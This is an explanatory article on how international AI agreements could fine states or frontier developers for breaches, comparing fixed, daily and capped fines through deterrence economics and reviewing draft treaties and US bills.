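# Fines for breaking international AI agreements: fixed, repeating and capped penalties

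## What would an international AI agreement penalise, and whom?

A fine for breaking an international AI agreement is money that a government, or a company that builds AI systems, would have to pay after breaking a rule that several states have agreed to. No AI agreement known at the end of 2026 includes one. Regulators already fine companies under national law every week, and a few international bodies can fine states.

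These agreements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of this work happens in the United States and China, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most advanced development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the usual reasons why separate national laws might not be enough: the supply chain for AI chips is global, the harm from a dangerous model would cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety.

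Whether such an agreement needs penalties depends partly on how tempting it is to cheat. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if that is right, each side has to believe that the other is holding back. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), includes an example treaty called *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It warns that without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. A penalty lowers what a state can expect to gain by cheating, and so gives the others some reason to trust the agreement.

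A Party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that joins an agreement. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains frontier models. Its home state is where it has its legal seat and most of its assets.

### What the rules could require

Most proposals start with a limit on training, usually measured in compute, the computing power used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, proposes regulation from 10²¹ FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI would begin to regulate only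 at 10²⁵, ten thousand times Miotti's starting point. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models already in public use, took roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, so a new run of the same size would break the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

Breaches of a compute limit are easier to prove because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so the limit has to change over time. Under the web draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. A new limit could therefore put a developer in breach halfway through a lawful run, so any fine for exceeding the limit would need a rule for runs already in progress.

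A second common duty is testing before release. An agreement could penalise either a missing test or a bad result. A missing test is easy to establish, but results are much harder to use because the science of evaluating models is immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions may still be of little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would deal with this by requiring developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Failure to supply it would be the breach, so the regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

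Agreements might also require reports of serious incidents and access for inspectors. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of American rules on frontier AI, describes a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. The web draft requires a state to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of the agency calling for a visit, and allows at most twenty such visits a year in any one country.

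Breaches of these duties can differ greatly. When an incident report is three weeks late, the regulator knows the deadline and can see that nothing has come, the developer can put things right by filing, and the harm grows more or less with the delay. A secret training run above the limit is harder to detect, because the people running it have every reason to hide it. By the time someone finds it, the finished model may exist as a file that its owner can copy, so stopping the run does not restore the earlier position. The gain may also be enormous, and a fine that would be sensible for a late report would be tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

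### Who would pay

If a treaty bans training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and a company uses three times that amount, the breach could lead to a fine in three ways.

On the state route, an international court or treaty body fines the company's home state. This fits how treaties normally work, since the state made the promise and failed to keep it. But the money comes from taxpayers, and the company keeps its model unless the government takes further action. One clear advantage of the state route is that it also covers a government that trains the forbidden model in its own laboratory.

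An international body can fine the developer directly. The fine then falls on the people who chose to break the rule, and they cannot count on a friendly government to be lenient. The European Commission has long fined companies this way under EU competition law. Outside the EU, states rarely give an international body such power over private firms. An AI agency would need both the power to impose a fine and a way to collect it.

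Under the national-law route, the treaty obliges each Party to pass a law with penalties, which the national regulator or court applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires its members to turn its prohibitions into national criminal law. Regulators and courts already exist and can collect fines from domestic bank accounts. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for fines on developers of general-purpose models. The weakness is that the home state may see the developer as a national champion and fine it lightly or late. The route would barely work for a state laboratory, because the government would be fining itself.

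A treaty could combine the routes, for instance by letting the national regulator act first and fining the home state only if the regulator does nothing within a set time.

### The parts of a fine

A late incident report is a convenient case for the basic vocabulary. The figures here are invented.

A **fixed fine** is a single sum for the breach, such as $1 million for a late report, however late it is. The agreement may set the sum in advance or let a court decide it case by case. A **periodic fine** adds a further sum for each day, month or year that the breach continues. At $100,000 a day, a report 30 days late costs $3 million.

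A **cap** is the most that the authority may charge for one breach. With a cap of $5 million, the daily fine above stops growing on day 50, however long the delay continues. An **aggregate cap** limits the total charged over time, for several breaches or by several authorities. If the fines for three reports each reached the $5 million cap, they would total $15 million, but an aggregate cap of $12 million would limit the total to that amount.

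**Escalation** is a planned increase in the penalty, or a switch to a harsher kind, when a developer or state repeats or continues a breach. A second late report might cost $200,000 a day instead of $100,000. But if the cap for each breach stays at $5 million, the developer reaches it on day 25 instead of day 50, and the most it can lose is unchanged. Anyone designing an escalating fine therefore also has to decide whether to raise the cap.

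### What existed at the end of 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and to report to a conference of all the Parties. They settle disputes about the text by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention sets no fines for states and does not require states to fine companies a set amount. It also does not limit training or cover national defence, so it would not apply to a secret training run in a military laboratory.

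The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, is an arrangement between one government and six companies, though it is sometimes discussed alongside international agreements. Tam counts it among the voluntary measures that the US administration prefers. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed some dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The reported terms include no penalty for a company that misses either date, and the board review is only an aim, which would be a poor basis for a penalty.

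Two declarations followed in November, one led by France and the other, the San Francisco Declaration, from Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of technology for AI. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Declaration records a shared understanding of which technologies the participants should protect from theft and illicit transfer. The reported text aims to keep technology away from hostile states, and it includes no restraint on the participants' own development and no penalty. Declarations of this sort are normally political statements that create no legal duty, so there is no breach to fine.

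Other plans are at an earlier stage. The EU AI Act Newsletter of 6 October 2026 reported a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for a monitoring body, and the United Kingdom is planning a compact for the G20 group of large economies. Penalties under either would still have to be negotiated. More than thirty political leaders have also backed a call for an international AI agency, according to a summary of LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*. LaForge and Orr recommend commercial pressure, in which a group of countries would open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing and independent audits.

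### What drafted treaties do about a breach

Researchers have drafted international AI agreements that go much further than anything governments have put into practice. The drafts contain strict limits and detailed inspection rules, but their provisions on breach rely on a wide range of measures that don't include financial penalties.

The web draft has the fullest procedure. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it and the treaty's agency. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, the matter goes to an Executive Council of fifteen members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which can order an inspection. The council decides by simple majority, with no veto. Under Article XI, if it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, "require relinquishment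 of AI hardware", "call for sanctions", or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XII defines these as a last resort and says that, except in emergencies, states should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Protective Actions can include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Neither article includes a fine.

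This leaves the council with awkward tools for minor breaches. Under the same draft, mistreatment of a whistleblower by a state, or disclosure of a whistleblower's identity by an official, goes to the council under the same paragraph of Article XI as a forbidden training run. The council could respond with extra monitoring, which may have little to do with the offence, or with chip restrictions and sanctions. Serious breaches raise a different problem, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, and evidence of such an attempt can justify Protective Actions. That presumption would cover a company that miscounted its FLOP as well as one that set out to deceive. Article XII requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, which should protect the company that miscounted, but a fine would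 give the council a more obviously proportionate option.

The drafters made this choice because they hold that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so setting a fine for it makes little sense. That reasoning is sound for building superintelligence itself, if one accepts their estimate of the danger. It applies much less well to late declarations, obstruction of inspectors and poor record-keeping, which will be common under any monitoring system. In a note, the drafters do suggest that states might punish individuals by extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence.

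MIRI's later report keeps the same general approach, with sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, the disruption of development, but changes who decides. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might expand later. It could penalise a third country without much trouble, but could hardly fine either founder unless the rules stopped members from voting in their own cases.

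Miotti's treaty is far less specific. Each state undertakes to take "appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty", to report anyone it suspects of developing highly dangerous systems to the Security Council, and to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The United States and China both hold vetoes on the Security Council, so a report about either would probably lead to no action. The treaty leaves an international agency for later talks, and the states could give it the power to fine when they set it up. States could also penalise developers under national law, since each accepts responsibility for regulating dangerous work by developers under its jurisdiction, but no clause says what penalties that law must contain. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti argued that a ban should begin with bilateral agreements.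 If two states had no agency above them, nobody could fine either one unless they appointed an arbitrator.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a different approach in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". A pause addresses the danger directly, which a fine cannot do, and it may cost a company racing its competitors more than most fines would. It is less useful once the forbidden training run is over, or when the offence was hiding the run from the auditors.

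*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals to build a pause into the hardware, in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke analyses a more pessimistic case, an agreement between the NATO countries and China with no such switch. He concludes that the great powers would face only minor material consequences for a violation, and that damage to their reputation would be the main reason to comply. A fine could add to the material consequences, but it would have to be significant compared with the expected gain from breaking the agreement. Finke assumes that these governments expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth.

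## How large must a fine be to make compliance worthwhile?

Economists have a standard way to work out how large a fine must be compared with the gain from breaking a rule. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that a punishment must outweigh the advantage of the offence. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) turned it into a formal model, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money elsewhere. The model probably fits a company planning a forbidden training run better than most burglars, since companies make forecasts and employ lawyers to estimate legal risks.

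### The basic condition

Let N be the net gain from a breach, meaning what the developer gets by breaking the rule, less its costs, compared with what it would get by complying. Let F be the fine, and p the detection probability, which is the chance that the authority finds the breach, proves it and makes the penalty stick. A developer that breaches collects N either way and pays F with probability p, so on average it pays p × F. The breach is a losing bet when

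p × F > N, which is the same as F > N / p.

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) state that someone who is indifferent to risk will break the law only if the gain exceeds the expected fine.

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year is considering a training run above a treaty's compute limit. The run would cost $1 billion, including the cost of hiding it, and the model would earn $4 billion more than any the developer could build lawfully, for a net gain of $3 billion. The detection probability is 0.5, which could be the case even with a capable authority. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of three steps (finding the run, proving who was responsible and winning the appeal), their combined chance is about 51 percent.

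If a developer would gain $3 billion from a breach and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $3 billion divided by 0.5, or $6 billion, to make compliance worthwhile. If the agreement caps the fine at $0.6 billion, or 3 percent of the developer's revenue, the expected loss is $0.3 billion, a tenth of the gain. Even certain detection would not deter the breach under that cap, because the developer would still be $2.4 billion better off after paying the fine.

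The fine needed rises steeply as detection gets worse:

| Detection probability | Fine must exceed | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3.3 billion | 17% |
| 0.5 | $6 billion | 30% |
| 0.15 | $20 billion | 100% |
| 0.01 | $300 billion | 1,500% |

In this simple version only the product of p and F matters, so a government could save money on inspectors by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a fine equal to everything the offender owns, combined with a low chance of detection. That approach fails when the gain is large, as in the last row of the table, where the fine would be fifteen years' revenue, more than any court could collect.

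An authority should work on whichever falls further short of what is needed, the fine or the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on India's data protection law. A company can comply at a cost of 100 million rupees a year, or run a 15 percent risk of losing 3.5 billion rupees, made up of the statutory maximum penalty of 2.5 billion and an assumed 1 billion in lost reputation. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and compliance would pay at any risk above roughly 3 percent. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the penalty. That is right when the penalty is 25 times the annual cost of compliance, but the invented developer faces a capped fine of one-fifth of its gain, so it would profit from a breach even if it were certain to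 be caught.

### Should the fine follow the harm or the gain?

Much of the economic literature bases the fine on harm instead. Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of police and courts, so he did not aim to stop every offence. If offenders are always caught, his ideal fine equals the harm done plus the cost of catching them. When detection is uncertain, Polinsky and Shavell divide the harm by the probability of detection. A breach that does $2 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being detected would therefore carry a fine of $4 million. Anyone who would gain more than the harm they cause will still commit the breach and accept the fine, which is the right outcome on this view.

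Basing the fine on harm makes sense for a late incident report. Suppose a week's delay does $1 million of harm because other developers learn of a fault too late, but the engineers who would have written the report spend the week containing the incident, which is worth $5 million. A $1 million fine lets them finish the more urgent job. A ban on large training runs has a different purpose, since the states that agreed to it have already decided that no private gain justifies a breach. Becker's model covers that case too. If every offence does more harm than the offender gains, and enforcement costs nothing, the ideal number of offences is zero and the fine only has to be high enough to deter them all.

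*Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman 1981) treats setting a punishment equal to the damage and setting it high enough to deter as special cases of one rule. The rule is that a punishment should equal the net cost to society of relaxing it just enough that one more crime occurs, which may be more or less than the damage. If the treaty's members regard a training run as a danger to everyone, the cost of one more would be very large, so the rule would set a fine close to one high enough to deter.

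A fine tied to the gain can fail to deter, though, if a court slightly underestimates the gain. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of an act that brings someone $1,000. If a court puts the gain at $950 and charges that amount, the person makes $50 by going ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. The paper also simulates a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. When errors in measuring the gain and the harm were at most a dollar, total welfare fell by 32 percent if courts charged people their gain and by less than 1 percent if courts charged them the harm. When errors in the harm could reach $25 and errors in the gain were still at most a dollar, the losses were 35 and 4 percent, respectively.

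An authority could easily make the same mistake with the invented developer. If it estimated the gain at $2.5 billion, it would set the fine at $5 billion, and the developer could expect to come out $0.5 billion ahead. Basing the fine on harm instead helps less here than in the simulation, because the advantage of harm-based fines depends on measuring harm reasonably well, and estimates of the harm from a frontier model range from nothing to human extinction. A treaty body would do better to treat its estimate of the gain as a minimum and add a generous margin, especially as developers know far more than regulators about what a model is worth to them.

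### Wrongful fines and the choice to stay outside

Setting a fine above the minimum needed to deter violations has a drawback if the authority sometimes fines the wrong party. A company can miscount its FLOP, or an inspector can misread a power bill. A heavier fine gives honest developers more to fear from such mistakes and makes staying out of the agreement more attractive.

A model posted online in August 2026 adds both complications to the basic condition. Its author says they have no formal training in computer science or game theory and used AI to check the calculations, but the algebra is short and correct. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat in secret, or stay out. The symbols are listed below with the model's illustrative values, which can be read as billions of euros.

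| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of being a member | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| G | Additional gain from cheating in secret | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding the breach | 0.10 |
| F | The fine, or an equivalent loss such as a licence | to be found |
| p_cheat | Chance of a fine for a member that cheats | 0.50 |
| p_honest | Chance of a fine for a member that follows the rules | 0.06 |

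An honest member receives V − C − p_honest × F. A cheat saves the cost of compliance and receives V + G − H − p_cheat × F. Staying outside pays zero. Honesty beats cheating when the first amount is greater than the second, and V cancels out of the comparison because both are members. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the fine:

F > (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest)

This is the basic condition with G + C − H as the net gain and a different denominator. The denominator changes because a fine discourages cheating only to the extent that cheats are more likely than honest members to receive it. If the authority fined both equally often, no fine, however large, would deter anyone.

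Honest membership beats staying outside when V − C − p_honest × F is greater than zero, which gives an upper bound:

F < (V − C) / p_honest

With the example values, the lower bound is 0.45 / 0.44, or 1.02, and the upper bound is 0.28 / 0.06, or 4.67. Any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 keeps honest developers in the agreement and makes cheating unprofitable.

In the model, the range of workable fines can disappear if the agreement covers too little of the world's frontier AI capacity, because membership is then worth less. The example assumes coverage of 60 percent. At 30 percent, the value of membership falls from 0.48 to 0.24 and the upper bound drops to 0.67. The lower bound is still 1.02, so any fine large enough to stop cheating would also drive honest developers away. With these values, no fine works if coverage is below about a third. An agreement with few members might therefore have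 to start with small fines for small breaches and introduce large fines after more states have joined.

For the invented developer, a 5 percent chance of a wrongful fine would raise the minimum fine from $6 billion to about $6.7 billion. If membership were worth $1 billion more to the developer than the cost of following the rules, the upper bound would be $20 billion, well above the minimum. If membership were worth only $0.3 billion more, no fine would work, because the upper bound would be $6 billion, which is below the minimum.

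The weakest assumption is that staying outside is worth nothing. A frontier developer outside the agreement could train the forbidden model openly, and if that brought it $3 billion, membership would have to offer at least as much. Market-access schemes like LaForge and Orr's lower the value of staying out, which allows members to set higher fines for cheating. A developer may also have no choice about joining, since its home state can join on its behalf and bind it by law. The upper bound then applies mainly to the state, which has to decide whether the agreement is worth the risk of wrongful fines on its own companies.

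*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for applicants who try to game a screening system in which some are audited. In a simulation of 120,000 applicants, unqualified people stopped cheating once the audit probability times the penalty reached what they could gain, but some qualified people did not apply because they feared a wrongful penalty. Many combinations of probability and penalty deterred the same cheats, but social welfare was highest at an intermediate mix. The screening firm had an incentive to choose the harshest penalties, and an AI agency short of inspectors would have much the same incentive.

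### When the prize is a lead in the race

The basic condition can be applied only if the gain from a breach can be estimated, which may not be possible for the most serious breaches. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race in which each side places enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, and suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative were falling behind a rival. People who would accept that risk are unlikely to be deterred by a fine. If the invented developer valued the lead at $1 trillion, the fine would have to exceed $2 trillion, a hundred times the developer's annual revenue.

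The gain from breaking an agreement also depends on what competitors do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choices and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a simplified game have much less at stake than the head of an AI company, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but cannot be used to calculate a fine. It suggests that a fine just large enough to deter a company with a secure lead would be too small for one that is behind, and that a fine that works at first might fail later if a rumour spread that a rival was cheating.

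That dependence can also help the agreement, because each developer that complies makes it less urgent for the others to cheat. A fine may therefore have to be very large only while trust is low. The White House Accord has no penalty and does not address how fast companies develop, and it does not slow the race in the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in that model either. If audits made safety research more productive, the laboratories would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

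Most breaches of an AI agreement would be for limited gains, not attempts to win the AI race outright. For example, a developer might skip a test to launch a month early, or exceed a limit by a tenth. An accountant could estimate the gain from such a breach, and a fine in the single-digit billions, or far less, may well be enough to deter it.

### Developers that cannot pay

A fine deters only up to the amount the offender can lose. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay what it owes "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 and behaves as if the liability were $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

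Suppose a court could reach only $4 billion of the invented developer's assets, including whatever the breach had earned. A $6 billion fine would then have the same effect as a $4 billion fine. The expected loss would be $2 billion against a gain of $3 billion, and raising the fine to $60 billion would not increase that loss. To deter the breach, the authority would have to raise the detection probability above 0.75.

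In Shavell's model, limited assets are less of a problem when a party can avoid the penalty by meeting a standard than when it must pay for any harm it causes. Meeting the standard removes the payment entirely, while taking care under the other rule only makes a payment less likely, so even a party with limited assets has a strong reason to meet the standard. A fine for exceeding a compute limit has this advantage. A rule that made developers pay for all damage from their models would not, and the damage could easily exceed any company's assets.

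Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines how far these problems affect frontier AI. He finds that companies could not pay for a catastrophe and that they see the race for market share as a matter of survival. He also considers whether they might count on a government rescue. A developer that expects a rescue also has less to fear from a fine if the state would end up paying it. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, which would charge companies for the risk in advance and check on those it covered. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research.

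Insurance suits accidents better than deliberate breaches. Shavell notes that an insurance contract may be void if it covers conduct against public policy, and insurance that paid a developer's fines for secret training runs would remove the reason for having fines. Even for accidents, he finds that compulsory insurance improves behaviour only if the insurer can see how careful its client is. Otherwise the client may take less care than before.

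Several of Shavell's other remedies would suit a treaty fine. The law could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, or pay a deposit, before starting a large training run. It could also make parent companies or major shareholders liable, which would give these wealthier parties a reason to control the developers. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements can keep out parties that have little money but would have done useful work. This objection is serious for small businesses in general, but weaker where the activity itself costs $1 billion.

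### Harm that money does not repair

Becker preferred fines to prison partly because an offender who pays for the full harm leaves the rest of society no worse off, and the payment uses up few resources. He accepted that when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, fines cannot fully compensate the victims and the law needs other punishments as well.

A fine cannot undo some of the harm that advanced AI could cause. It cannot bring back a model that others have copied, or restore lives lost in an attack that the model made possible. In the most extreme case, nobody would be left to pay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. When their capabilities run ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A fine payable after such a disaster would add nothing to the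 loss the companies already face.

A fine for an unsafe act can still fall due before any disaster, which is a good reason to penalise the forbidden training run instead of waiting for the damage. But deterrence always leaves some breaches. Polinsky and Shavell find that a government should normally tolerate a few offences whose harm exceeds the gain, because catching the last offenders costs more than it is worth. That is sensible for pollution or late reports, but when one breach could be catastrophic, deterring nineteen developers out of twenty is not enough.

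### Decision-makers who do not bear the fine

This section has so far treated the developer as a single decision-maker that weighs its own gains and losses. In a real company, a few executives decide whether to comply, but the shareholders pay the fine. A chief executive might receive a $50 million bonus when a model launches and leave a year later. If the authority takes three years to prove the breach, the $6 billion fine falls on people who had no part in the decision.

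Some economists have argued that it should not matter whether the law fines the company or its staff, because the company can shift the burden through its contracts, for example by reclaiming bonuses. That works only for sums that individuals can pay, so a company could not recover $6 billion from an executive. Shavell therefore includes criminal penalties among his remedies, since the fear of prison can influence someone who has little money at stake. Because prison costs the public money, Polinsky and Shavell would use it only after raising the fine to the most the offender can pay. Instead of prison, a treaty could require national laws that ban responsible executives from the industry or delay their bonuses until inspectors have cleared the model.

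The gap is even wider for states, because a minister who approves a secret programme does not pay the fine and may be out of office when it arrives.

### Better detection and earlier intervention

Raising the detection probability helps with several of these problems. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the fine that the hypothetical developer must face from $6 billion to $3.3 billion, which more companies could pay and more states might accept. Unlike a higher fine, it doesn't hurt honest members, so long as the extra inspections don't produce extra mistakes. Becker adds that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size, while cautious offenders do the opposite. If the founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident optimists, as Trout suggests, better detection would deter them more than a proportionally larger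 fine.

The highest achievable probability of detection depends on what the developer is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced, and that much of the remainder probably can be too. That would leave on the order of a million chips, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Its authors think that concealing 100,000 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia model, would be difficult, but they could not fully rule out a hidden site of that size.

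Electricity use is another clue to hidden computing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only around 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. However, computing per watt was growing about 1.6-fold each year, and at that pace the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts after three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, but notes that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which are harder to find. Limits on research would be even harder to police than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, including some for finding covert projects, but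 they are not a working system. Whistleblowers may be the best hope of detecting small or well-hidden projects, because every secret training run needs staff.

The fine needed for deterrence depends on when the developer is caught as well as how likely that is. The calculations above assumed that the developer keeps the finished model even if the authority catches it. Suppose instead that inspectors shut the run down before it ends, but after the developer has spent its $1 billion. With an even chance of this, the developer expects half of a $3 billion gain minus half of a $1 billion loss, or $1 billion overall. A fine of just over $2 billion would then deter it, instead of one above $6 billion. If inspectors could stop three runs out of four in time, the expected gain and loss would cancel out, and the run would not be worth starting even without a fine. With fines capped at $0.6 billion,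 which is too low to deter a developer that keeps its model, stopping two runs out of three would be enough.

Early intervention also works on developers that no fine can deter. A developer that values the lead at $1 trillion would still risk the fine, but the authority would stop the training run before it produced a model. This is the strongest argument for the power to pause development that Scholefield and colleagues propose, and for requiring approval before a large run begins. Early intervention depends on the authority knowing what to look for and on its inspectors gaining access.

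Fines for refusing an inspection can help inspectors gain access if they are large enough. If the fine for refusing is $10 million and the fine for a proven breach is $6 billion, a guilty developer will refuse. The penalty for obstruction has to be close to the penalty for any breach it could hide, or refusal itself has to be grounds for shutting down the data centre.

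## What is the difference between a fixed fine and one that repeats?

A developer that turns away inspectors can end the breach at any time by letting them in. If the penalty is a single fine of $10 million, the developer owes the same amount whether it does so the next day or never, so the fine gives it no reason to hurry. If the fine is $1 million for each day of refusal, the developer owes less the sooner it lets them in.

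A fixed fine suits a breach that is already complete, such as a false statement to a regulator. The offender cannot undo the breach, so the prospect of paying the fine has to deter it beforehand. The basic condition for deterrence describes this case.

A repeating fine puts pressure on a party to end an ongoing breach. The EU's highest court, for example, imposes daily fines on member states that ignore its judgments. By the time an authority charges a repeating fine, it usually knows about the breach and can prove it. The daily rate therefore only has to exceed what the offender gains from continuing for one more day, and doesn't have to be higher to make up for a low chance of detection.

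A developer gains little from each day it delays an incident report. If writing the report would occupy engineers who cost $20,000 a day, a fine of $100,000 a day is ample. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion gains much more by continuing its violation. Suppose its forbidden model earns $4 billion evenly over two years, or about $5.5 million a day. The $1 billion it spent on training and concealment can't be recovered, so it no longer affects the decision. The developer is therefore better off withdrawing the model only if the daily fine exceeds about $5.5 million.

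Withdrawing the model doesn't return what the developer has already earned, though. If inspectors took a year to find the model, it would have brought in $2 billion by then, and a daily fine that starts on discovery would not recover any of that money. A serious breach may therefore need both a fixed fine for the gain already made and a periodic fine to stop further gains.

Whether a breach counts as continuing depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty only forbids training runs above a compute limit, the breach ends when the run does. If it also forbids keeping or using the resulting model, the developer remains in breach, and can be fined daily, until it deletes the model.

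### Daily fines in AI proposals

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose national databases in which developers would have to register frontier models before release. They discuss one-off and periodic fines, and call both "fixed" because the amount does not depend on the company's size. Their example is the register of overseas entities at Companies House, the British company registry, where an offender can face a single penalty, a daily penalty until it complies, or both. They think flat sums would be hard to set for AI because developers range from small academic teams to very rich laboratories. They recommend either a share of annual turnover or a flat daily fine, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are.

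That scheme relies mainly on a rule that businesses may use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure. Like a repeating fine, the rule costs the developer more each day, because it loses sales until it registers the model. These losses are larger for more commercially valuable models, whereas a flat daily fine is the same for all of them.

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the strictest treaty proposals. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting those duties.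 The penalty for breaking either rule would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", with no upper limit and no grace period.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has introduced two bills with lower rates. The first would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and would fine them at least $100,000 for each day an offending model stays available, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Warner introduced the second with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would set up an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. The three senators tried to force a vote on it, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes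 AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

The reported penalty in the second bill is up to $250,000. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes it once as "per violation, per day" and once as just per day. A developer with four violations would owe up to $1 million a day on the first reading and up to $250,000 a day on the second.

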